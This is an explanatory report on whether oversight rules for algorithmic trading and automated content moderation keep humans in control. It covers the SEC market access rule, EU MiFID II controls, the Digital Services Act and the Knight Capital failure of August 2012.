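# Oversight rules for automated trading and content moderation, and whether they kept humans in control

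## Two sectors that automated early, and the rules written for them

Stock markets and large online platforms let software make individual decisions earlier than most other parts of the economy. In algorithmic trading, a computer program chooses the price, size or timing of an order to buy or sell. In automated content moderation, a program checks what users post and removes or restricts posts that appear to break the law or the platform's terms. A faulty trading program can send thousands of unwanted orders before anyone notices, and a faulty filter can remove millions of lawful posts. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom responded to these risks with rules that assign tasks to people. Depending on the rule, a person sets limits before the software runs, responds to its warnings, switches it off, certifies that it works or reviews complaints about its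 results.

### The path of an order

Twenty-five years ago, a pension fund manager who wanted to buy 100,000 shares of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) would have telephoned a broker, who would have passed the order to a colleague on the exchange floor. Other traders who learned of a large order could buy ahead of it and push the price up, so the floor broker had to decide whom to tell and how much of the order to mention. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (Angel, Harris and Spatt, 2010) describes floor brokers who showed an order's full size only to traders they trusted, and dealers who gave better prices to clients they judged unlikely to have inside knowledge of where the price was heading. Trading in NYSE-listed shares stayed mainly manual until October 2006, according to the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a review of stock trading by the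 US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By then, shares listed on the rival NASDAQ market had traded electronically for years.

Today the manager may still make the decision to buy, perhaps prompted by a statistical model, but software does most of what follows. The manager picks a trading strategy, and the broker's algorithm divides the large "parent" order into many small "child" orders, which it sends to different exchanges over minutes or hours. The average trade in NYSE-listed shares fell from 724 shares in 2005 to 268 in 2009. At that size, the fund's purchase takes about 370 trades. Before each child order reaches an exchange, the broker's pre-trade controls automatically check details such as its price and size.

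More software handles the order at the exchange. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2020) describes the steps at the London Stock Exchange. A gateway checks that the message is complete, stays within the sender's risk limit and does not look like a typing error. A sequencer then merges the messages from all the gateways into one queue for each share, and the matching engine takes them one at a time. If a new buy order offers at least the price of a waiting sell order, the two trade. The best-priced waiting order goes first, and among orders at the same price the oldest does.

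No step in this chain requires human action. Angel and his co-authors described a market run by computers "with little human interaction or real-time oversight". People choose strategies, set the limits that the automatic checks enforce, and watch the results on screens. A few people still trade on the floor of the NYSE, the only one of 13 registered US exchanges to keep human floor traders, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots*. The study it reports found that market quality fell when the pandemic closed the floor in 2020, so automation had not made those traders redundant.

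Speed explains much of the change. According to the SEC, the NYSE's average time to execute a small order that could trade immediately fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Daily trades in its listed shares rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million over roughly the same period. The fastest traders now compete over millionths of a second. Aquilina and colleagues examined every message between traders and the London exchange for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 150,000 messages a day for each company. They looked for races, in which several traders tried to take or cancel the same quoted price. Each of the 100 largest companies had about 537 races a day, and the winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

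A firm can lose money in such a race by being slow. Suppose it offers to sell a share at £10.00, and the price of a closely related investment jumps, making £10.00 too cheap. The firm tries to withdraw the offer while its rivals try to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so even a tiny lead is enough to win. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to a change on a screen, at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin, so a firm that asked an employee to approve every price change would lose nearly all of these races. Most trading does not happen in races, which accounted for about 22% of trading volume in the largest companies' shares. But the pension fund's broker faces the same fast competitors whenever it leaves an order waiting at a fixed price.

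Lower trading costs were another reason to automate. In February 2010, Angel and colleagues reported that commissions had fallen and the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed, and they credited much of the improvement to automation. Knight Capital, an electronic trading firm, had commissioned their paper, though they kept editorial control. They also warned, less than three months before the Flash Crash, that no market-wide system existed to deal in real time with a "computer-generated meltdown".

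### What the law counts as algorithmic trading

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm, with "limited or no human intervention", automatically determines individual parameters of orders, such as whether to start the order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it after submission. The *algorithmic trading* entry in the glossary of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has the same wording. The definition leaves out systems that only route orders to an exchange, process them without determining any parameter, confirm them or handle completed trades.

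A more detailed EU regulation leaves firms little room to avoid the second condition by having traders approve each order. Under its Article 18, which Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces in the UK version, human intervention counts as limited or absent wherever an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders according to pre-determined parameters.

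In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, noted in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they go out, and may claim that this puts them outside the definition of algorithmic trading. ESMA rejected the claim because an algorithm still determines parameters of the order, even if a trader approves it. Trading falls outside the definition only if people determine all the parameters.

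Trading is not algorithmic if a program alerts a trader to an opportunity and the trader then sets the terms and executes the order by hand. It is algorithmic if a program splits a large order into smaller ones, even when a trader clicks to release them. Using a router that only picks the exchange doesn't count as algorithmic trading, but using a "smart" router that also sets another parameter, such as the size of the order, does.

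This definition covers almost every professional trading firm. In a non-binding briefing, ESMA wrote that professional trading without computer algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays", though it gave no count of firms or trades to support this observation. By the briefing's reading, a firm must still test, limit and monitor its algorithms when a human clicks to approve each order, because the definition depends on who chose the order's terms.

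### The path of a post

On early forums and social networks, a moderator typically read a post after another user had reported it, and decided whether it should stay. On a large platform today, a classifier usually checks the post first. A classifier is a program trained on examples, often labelled by people, to estimate how likely a new item is to break a particular rule. The platform's software removes the post or limits who can see it if the estimate is high enough, and leaves it up if the estimate is low. Platforms can send uncertain cases to human moderators, who also review some of the posts that users report. People write the rules and choose how high an estimate must be before the software removes a post.

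Software may find a post, decide what to do with it, or do both. The European Commission's public database of moderation decisions records automatic detection and automatic decision in separate fields. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation around an election, analyses data that include both fields. If software finds a post and a moderator removes it, a person has made the decision, but if software does both, the post is removed without a person judging it first.

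In the EU, the platform must then give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to the Commission's database, as *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) explains. The user can appeal to the platform through what EU law calls an internal complaint, or take the dispute to a certified independent body whose decisions do not bind the platform. If the removal was fully automatic, an appeal may be the first time a person looks at the post.

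The volume of uploads made it impractical for humans to review every item in content moderation, as speed had made it impractical for them to review every trade. The short-video platform TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last three months of 2025, roughly 0.5% of all uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Those figures imply about 35 billion uploads in the quarter, or 380 million a day. If a moderator spent 30 seconds on each, TikTok would need almost 400,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in August 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million uploads there, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review.

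At this scale, even a small error rate affects many people. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically, and said that 97.6% of the automatic decisions later proved accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The other 2.4% would be about 2.5 million removals in six months. Across platforms, users filed 165 million internal appeals in two years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*.

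The platforms supply these numbers themselves, and their quality is uneven. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the 630 million statements of reasons that eight large platforms filed in the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day. They found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness across the platforms' reporting. They also cite earlier research that found X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed heavy use of fully automated moderation in their published reports, but described their actions as not fully automated in the Commission's database.

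People can correct software's decisions afterwards more easily in moderation than in trading. A platform can restore a removed post, and a moderator can spend a minute reviewing it the next day, although the post may have lost its audience by then. A completed trade usually stands, and hundreds more may follow while someone examines it. Trading rules therefore involve people mostly before the software runs or when it needs to be stopped, while EU platform law relies more on review after the software has acted.

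### The regulators and the sequence of rules

In the United States, the SEC regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives such as futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. National authorities supervise trading firms in the EU, and ESMA works to make that supervision consistent. The UK divides the work between the FCA, which oversees market conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that checks the financial soundness of banks and the largest investment firms. The PRA's rulebook has the same core definition of algorithmic trading as MiFID II. The European Commission is the main EU enforcer for online platforms and supervises those with at least 45 million users in the EU. In July 2026, it sent TikTok preliminary findings that minors' accounts fell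 short of the required safety standards (European Commission, *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The main events and laws came in this order:

- **May 2010:** In the Flash Crash, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.
- **November 2010:** The SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to markets to keep risk controls on the orders they send. It had proposed the rule in January, before the crash.
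- **August 2012:** Faulty software at Knight Capital sent a flood of unintended orders to the market.
- **May 2014:** The EU adopted MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018. A detailed regulation known as RTS 6 sets out how firms must test, limit, monitor and stop their algorithms.
- **October 2022:** The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms moderate content and handle complaints. It has applied to most platforms since February 2024.
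- **2024:** The EU adopted the AI Act. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, those in the listed categories that carry the Act's strictest duties.

The people given a task by these rules may have the time, information and power to change what the software does, or they may be approving results they have no practical way to change. In the second case, the rules gave them a role on paper but did not keep them in charge.

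## What it means for a rule to keep humans in control

People have authority over an automated system when they can decide what it may do and change its results, and have enough information and time to do so. For example, a risk manager decides what a trading program may do by capping the size of its orders, and a moderator changes a classifier's result by restoring a post it removed. These powers are of little use to someone who cannot recognise a mistake or who learns of it too late.

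A moderator with full authority can still judge badly and restore a post that should have stayed down. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, therefore set a standard based on results, which is whether the person can reliably reduce risk. They require "causal power", the ability to make a relevant difference, and "epistemic access", enough knowledge of the situation to act well. The person must also have self-control and intentions that fit the role. A trader whose bonus depends on completed orders may have the power and knowledge to refuse a bad one, but little wish to do so.

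### Five tests of authority

Five questions help to show how much authority a rule gives someone:

1. Does the person know enough to judge the decision?
2. Is there time to act?
3. Can the person change the result?
4. Does using that power in fact change results?
5. Could people take the decision back from the software?

To review a classifier's decision, a moderator needs to see the post in context, understand the rule the classifier applied and know what restoring the post would do, but does not need perfect knowledge. People who have this information may still fail to use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to Sterz and colleagues, the bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because someone who rarely finds a mistake has good reason to attend to other work. Seeing the machine's answer first can also sway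 a reviewer towards it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The organisation can then count how often the two differ.

The time test compares the time available with the time a competent person needs. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. The drivers were formally in charge at impact but had no time to steer. Longer windows can also be too short. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, which they used mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified the target.

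Some people have time and information but only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was used, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS also warns that staff may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. Employees have little real authority to override a system if they expect to be punished for doing so, or for falling behind while they decide.

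Results can show whether people use the power they have. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on a program called MIDAS to identify benefit fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong, according to Crootof and colleagues. The reviewers still let many false accusations through. They probably prevented some, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

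The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests measuring how many errors staff detect as well as how often they intervene, because people sometimes override correct outputs. A high number of interventions is not a sign of success. If a system needs frequent correction to avoid harm, the EDPS advises against putting it into use until its designers have fixed the problem.

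People can take a decision back from software only if they can do its work once it is switched off. The EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of how well operators decide without the system, which would show whether they have kept the skill. A broker's traders could handle a few urgent orders by hand, but even skilled ones could not send thousands of small orders as fast as an algorithm. TikTok receives too many uploads for moderators to check each one, so it could realistically take back only part of the task, such as decisions to close accounts.

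The answers will often be matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues say the same about effective oversight, and add that how much a person needs depends on the setting. A moderator needs less time and context to hide a single comment than to close a business's account.

### Preserved, relocated and formalized authority

People keep their authority if they still decide the same matter after automation. At a hypothetical broker, software prepares orders, but a rule requires a trader to approve any order above £50 million. The trader sees the client's instructions, has ten minutes to check them, and turns down several orders a year, which the software then does not send.

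Authority is relocated when people stop making one kind of decision and start making another. For example, a platform's moderators might once have judged every reported post. Now a classifier does this, and a policy team sets the confidence threshold at which it removes a post. The team can change what happens to thousands of posts by moving that threshold, but nobody on the team reviews individual posts.

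Authority is formalized if the rule gives a person a role that does not change outcomes. Suppose an officer must sign a daily list of 40,000 posts that software has already removed, and no post has ever been restored because the officer objected.

Moving human review from individual decisions to the system as a whole can be a deliberate choice. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Griffin and Stallman argue against giving every complaint a quick human look. They propose that a smaller, better-paid group of experts study representative samples of moderation decisions and use what they learn to improve the software. Such a group could correct a fault that affects thousands of posts but that a moderator reviewing individual complaints might never notice. The drawback is that no person may ever consider a post outside the sample.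 Griffin and Stallman accept this for minor decisions but would generally let users appeal to a human before losing access to a platform completely.

When authority moves to someone else, the five tests apply to the new role. For example, the policy team that sets the classifier's threshold needs to know how many lawful posts each setting would remove. If the team does not know this, or if managers ignore its choices, its role is also a formality.

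### Whose authority a rule protects

A system's operator, the firm that runs it, the users it affects and the public regulator can all have some authority over it. Giving one more authority may leave another with less. If a firm blocks all orders above a certain size and lets no trader override the block, the firm gains control and its traders lose discretion. If a regulator can suspend trading, firms lose the power to decide whether to continue. A user who can complain to an independent body about a platform gains a way to challenge it, even if the platform keeps the final say.

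A case at Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows how authority can be divided within and around a single company. In May 2023 a news outlet shared a video of a Pakistani politician calling in parliament for public officials, including himself, to be hanged. According to Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement, and two human reviewers then disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Meta's policy experts decided that it did not. Meta chose to refer the case to its Oversight Board, which upheld their decision. The two reviewers took part in the process, but the power to settle the matter lay with Meta's experts rather than with either reviewer.

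Less prominent posts seldom receive this much attention. Griffin and Stallman describe moderators who follow rigid procedures and must meet quotas that leave no room for nuance. If a law requires "human review" and a platform assigns it to these workers, the person reviewing a post may not be free to disagree with the software. The managers who write the procedures and set the quotas have far more authority over the outcome.

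Regulators also need their own authority. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's 2019 policy paper on AI ethics, includes in its requirement for human oversight a condition that public authorities can use their oversight powers. A firm's staff might pass all five tests while the regulator has too little information to tell.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

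The same Commission paper defines three common terms for people's roles in overseeing a system. A human "in the loop" intervenes in every decision cycle. The Commission considered this "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A human "on the loop" can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human "in command" oversees the system's overall activity, including its social effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

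At a trading firm, a trader who approves each order is "in the loop." A trader who watches the orders on a screen and can cancel them is "on the loop." The executives who choose whether to run the algorithm, and in which markets, are "in command."

Whether a person is in the loop depends on how someone describes the task. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the task is moving the lift between floors, a machine does it alone, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. The pension fund manager from the previous section is in the loop for the decision to buy, but not for the hundreds of small trades that follow. A broker could therefore accurately describe this purchase as either human-controlled or fully automated.

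Position is also a poor guide to authority. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision as being in the loop, even someone who cannot do the job the regulator had in mind. They chose this broad definition because laws often put people in that situation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who is a necessary causal link in each decision, from a person on the loop, who is not but can step in. On this account, an attentive monitor may provide better oversight than an approver who signs everything. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), which is about military AI, DiNapoli goes further and argues that the concept of the loop comforts people but is no longer useful for complex systems. The concept still helps to identify which decision a rule assigns to a person, but the five tests are needed to find out whether the person can make it.

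Human control also depends on when a person can intervene. Vargas Penagos distinguishes "oversight" or "control", which imply continuous monitoring and influence, from "review", which means evaluating a decision already made. A trader watching a live algorithm exercises oversight, while a moderator answering a complaint about a removed post carries out a review. Even if the moderator has full power to restore the post, it may already have been offline for days.

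### Why regulators include a person

Crootof and colleagues found that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely explain what the person is for. An early version of their article listed six purposes, each of which requires something different of the person.

| Purpose | What the person does | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, bias and results that do not suit the case | Power to change the result |
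| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | Insight into how the system reached it |
| Dignitary | Shows respect for the individual affected | Disputed: human attention alone, or a real chance to hear and respond to the individual |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | Power, information, judgement and time, if the blame is to be fair |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | Ability to explain it and enter information |
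| Preserving jobs | Keeps a paid position | Presence |

Suppose a platform employs someone to answer complaints about removed posts. This employee can see why the classifier removed a post and explains the reasons clearly, but cannot restore it. The role serves the justificatory and interface purposes but not the corrective one. Now suppose another employee can restore posts but never writes to users. This employee fixes errors, but users whose complaints fail never find out why.

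A person can also be held accountable for a system without having authority over it. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for someone who absorbs blame without having had the power to prevent the harm. They describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors. Confusion over a new navigation system had left the crew unable to tell which station was steering. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology faced any known consequences. A rule that requires a named person to sign for a system makes it easier to assign blame, but doesn't by itself give that person control.

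Not every purpose of human oversight suits every sector. Griffin and Stallman consider correcting errors, giving reasons and making decisions understandable the most relevant aims for complaints about moderation. They reject preserving jobs as a reason for human review, because the work is often badly paid and distressing, and they doubt that a quick review by an overworked moderator respects anyone's dignity. They add that the law already deals with platforms' liability, so it does not need a human reviewer for that purpose. The case for using human review to protect dignity is even weaker in trading, because most orders do not judge a person.

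The published version of *Humans in the Loop* lists three more purposes for including a person. The person may provide resilience by taking over when a system fails, add friction by slowing it down, or serve as a "stand-in" who shows that the regulator has done something. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins, though they offer no count. A person who serves only as a stand-in has only formalized authority. But a role that changes no outcomes can still be worth having, for example if it gives a user an honest explanation. A rule can therefore fail to keep people in control and still succeed at something else.

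### A trader who never refuses an order

Suppose a trader must approve every order an algorithm proposes. The trader approves 500 orders a day and refuses none over a year of 250 trading days.

Several EU authorities would disregard the trader's approvals when classifying the system. ESMA would still call this algorithmic trading. The consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) says that a decision without meaningful human intervention counts as "solely" automated in data protection law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act take a similar position on people who cannot overturn a system's output. These positions help determine which law applies, but they don't establish whether this trader could stop a bad order.

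We cannot tell from the approval record either, because the number of refusals depends on how many bad orders the algorithm proposes. The trader saw 125,000 orders in the year. If one in 1,000 was faulty, the trader approved about 125 faulty orders. If only one in a million was faulty, there is an 88% chance that none of the year's orders were faulty, and even a perfect checker would probably have refused nothing. Under the stricter rule in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, anyone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That conclusion is sound at an error rate of one in 1,000 but goes too far at one in a million.

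The firm can learn more by planting errors. The EDPS checklist recommends introducing simulated anomalies regularly, where this is safe, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. The firm might slip 20 faulty orders into the queue over several months, with a safeguard that keeps them from reaching the exchange. If the trader refuses 18 of them and the software obeys, the trader has real authority but has had little occasion to use it. If the trader approves all 20, the authority is only formal. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because a trader who catches an order with an absurd price might still miss a plausible order sent twice.

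The firm should also examine a sample of the approvals, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for detecting rubber-stamping. At 500 orders in an eight-hour day, the trader has less than a minute for each, even without breaks. Records might show that the trader approved some orders within two seconds, or before opening the client's instructions.

The trader may influence orders before they reach the approval screen, because programmers who expect a refusal may stop the algorithm from proposing doubtful ones. The firm could check for this by looking for changes that programmers made because of the trader's objections. Without such evidence or a good result on the planted errors, the approvals give little reason for confidence. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.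 For this firm, that would mean limiting the algorithm's orders on the assumption that the trader will approve every one.

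## Limits set before trading starts: the market access rule and Knight Capital

An automatic limit on orders works even when no trader is paying attention. The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to have such limits. US exchanges admit only registered brokers as members, so other investors' orders reach an exchange under a broker's identifier. By 2010 some brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds use their identifiers to send orders straight to the exchange with no checks, a practice known as "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, cites estimates that naked access accounted for 10% to 38% of US share trading.

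The SEC gave an example of what could go wrong. A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

### What the market access rule requires

A broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. Its software must reject any order that would take total exposure, including orders that have not yet traded, past the threshold. One firm asked the SEC to let brokers count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because a fast algorithm can build up a large exposure before its trades are counted. A broker may give less weight to orders that rarely result in a trade if a reasonable model supports the discount and the broker keeps checking the model.

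The software must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to duplicate earlier orders. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2.00 but enters 2 shares at $2,000.00. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on total value would miss the mistake, but a check against the current market price would catch it.

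Other checks block customers from buying or selling securities they aren't allowed to trade and keep unauthorised people out of the trading system. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report of each trade immediately, but they can investigate possible fraud or manipulation later.

The broker itself must control the financial limits. It may buy the software from an independent supplier, but it can't use a system that the customer built, because the customer would be policing itself. Only the broker's own staff may decide to change a limit during the day.

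The rule also requires a broker to keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Some firms wanted a chief risk officer or an outside company to sign instead, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive or an equivalent officer. It expected the requirement to make business and compliance staff talk to each other.

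The rule contains no dollar figures. It requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls, and the SEC expected a broker serving small investors to choose different settings from one serving high-speed traders. People therefore choose and adjust the thresholds, read the reports, and review and certify the system. Nobody has to approve individual orders, because the SEC had concluded that in fast electronic markets the financial controls must be automatic and act before an order reaches the exchange.

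### The five controls in EU law

The EU's rules are more specific about the checks. RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), distinguishes between checks before an order goes out, alerts during trading, and controls afterwards. Article 15, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, lists the pre-trade checks. The regulation sets no figures, so the examples in this table are hypothetical.

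| Control | What it limits | Example of what it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The price of an order, singly and over a period | A bid of €15 for a share trading at €10 |
| Maximum order value | The money in one order | A €50 million order from a desk that usually sends €50,000 |
| Maximum order volume | The number of shares or contracts in one order | An order for 2 million shares instead of 2,000 |
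| Maximum messages limit | How many new, changed or cancelled orders the firm sends | 5,000 messages in a second from a program that normally sends 50 |
| Repeated execution throttle | How many times a strategy has run | The 101st run of a strategy with a limit of 100 |

The limits on value and volume catch different mistakes. An order for 2 million shares at one cent each is worth only €20,000, so it could pass a limit on value and still be far too large for the market in that share.

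When a strategy reaches its limit on repeated executions, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm can release a single blocked order in exceptional circumstances, if its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorises it. In both cases the software stops first, which gives a person time to look into the cause before deciding whether trading should continue.

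Firms must base their market and credit limits on factors such as their capital, their appetite for risk and their experience of algorithmic trading. They must also adjust these limits when changes in prices or trading conditions alter how much their orders affect the market. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA said trading, risk management and compliance staff should set the controls together. It classes the mandatory controls as hard blocks, which traders cannot override.

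### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Brokers had to comply with the US rule from July 2011, although the SEC postponed some requirements until that November. The whole rule was in force when Knight Capital lost control of its trading system in the summer of 2012. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), reconstructs what happened.

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. One of its main systems was a router called SMARS, which split parent orders into child orders and sent those to the market. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter in that code had stopped the router once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg. From then on, anything that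 activated Power Peg would make the router send child orders without stopping.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, technicians installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one of them missed the eighth server, which still held the old code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

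The first signs of trouble were automatic e-mails that an internal system began sending at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. They referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally did not review them when they arrived, and no one acted on them.

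After the market opened, seven servers processed the new programme's orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for customers who already had all their shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but this information did not reach the router.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in the firm's 33 Account. This account temporarily held several kinds of trades, including any that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. Because it mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

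Knight had no procedures to guide employees through a serious incident, and its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, since undoing the latest change is a common response when software fails after an update. This made the problem worse because incoming orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, a decision that later rules on kill switches address.

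Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In 80 of those stocks, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

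In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors who traded in those 45 minutes got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

In October 2013 Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to hire an independent consultant and pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its trading loss. The settlement was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

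### How quickly Knight passed its limit

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account's gross position, the sum of what it had bought and what it had sold short. After 45 minutes, the account held unwanted positions of $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, or $6.65 billion in total. The total grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in about 0.8 seconds.

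The rate must have varied, and it may have been lower before staff removed the new code from the other seven servers. But even at a tenth of the average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about eight seconds.

Knight's software did not stop orders at that point because the firm had not connected the account's limit to any automatic block. Knight relied on PMON, a monitoring tool that showed positions only after the trades had happened. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It also didn't display limits, so anyone watching had to remember that this account's limit was $2 million. When trading was heavy, as it was that morning, PMON's reports were late and inaccurate.

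A better screen would not have kept Knight within its limit. Suppose an employee had been watching an accurate, instant display, knew the limit and had a working stop button. If that person needed ten seconds to notice the figure, rule out a display error and press the button, Knight would still have built up about $25 million of unwanted positions at the average rate, more than twelve times its limit. That would have been far better than 45 minutes without a stop.

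An automatic block could have limited Knight's loss, which was about 7% of its final positions. At the same ratio, a $2 million position would have lost about $140,000. This estimate is rough because much of the loss depended on how prices moved and how Knight sold the positions, but it shows how much the missing connection added to the loss.

Some pre-trade controls would not have helped. A cap on the size of each order would probably have let nearly all of Knight's orders through, because the average trade was for about 100 shares. Knight had a form of price collar, which kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening and Knight meant them for the opening auction. The EU's later limits on messages and repeated executions address this kind of fault more directly, but only if a firm sets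 them low enough.

The most direct safeguard would have been to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a control the SEC said Knight lacked. In 2026 ESMA told firms that it expects them to check both each child order and the running total of child orders against the parent order, so that an algorithm caught in a loop cannot exceed the amount the customer asked for.

Knight had the necessary technology. One of its trading groups already automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss. But the firm had not built a similar stop into the router that sent its orders to the market.

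### The reviews and the chief executive's certificate

The market access rule required Knight to look for gaps of this kind. Knight's compliance department began an assessment with business and technology staff before the July 2011 deadline, and they concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, they had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended. This method could not reveal missing controls, and they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

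Knight's written description of its controls had gaps too. An early version left out a trading group that produced a large share of Knight's orders. The description did not include another desk until July 2012, although that desk had sent erroneous trades over the previous months. Staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to record that the controls existed.

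Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. It tested its disaster recovery system over a weekend using artificial data, and on Monday morning one desk mistakenly kept using that data to generate prices. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for different reasons.

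In March 2012, less than five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate. He certified that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC found that the wording was accidental, and that he had not noticed it and believed he was certifying compliance. He had received a report with supporting certificates from eight senior employees, who also believed that Knight complied. The SEC still treated the certificate as a breach. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to check the wording of their own certificates.

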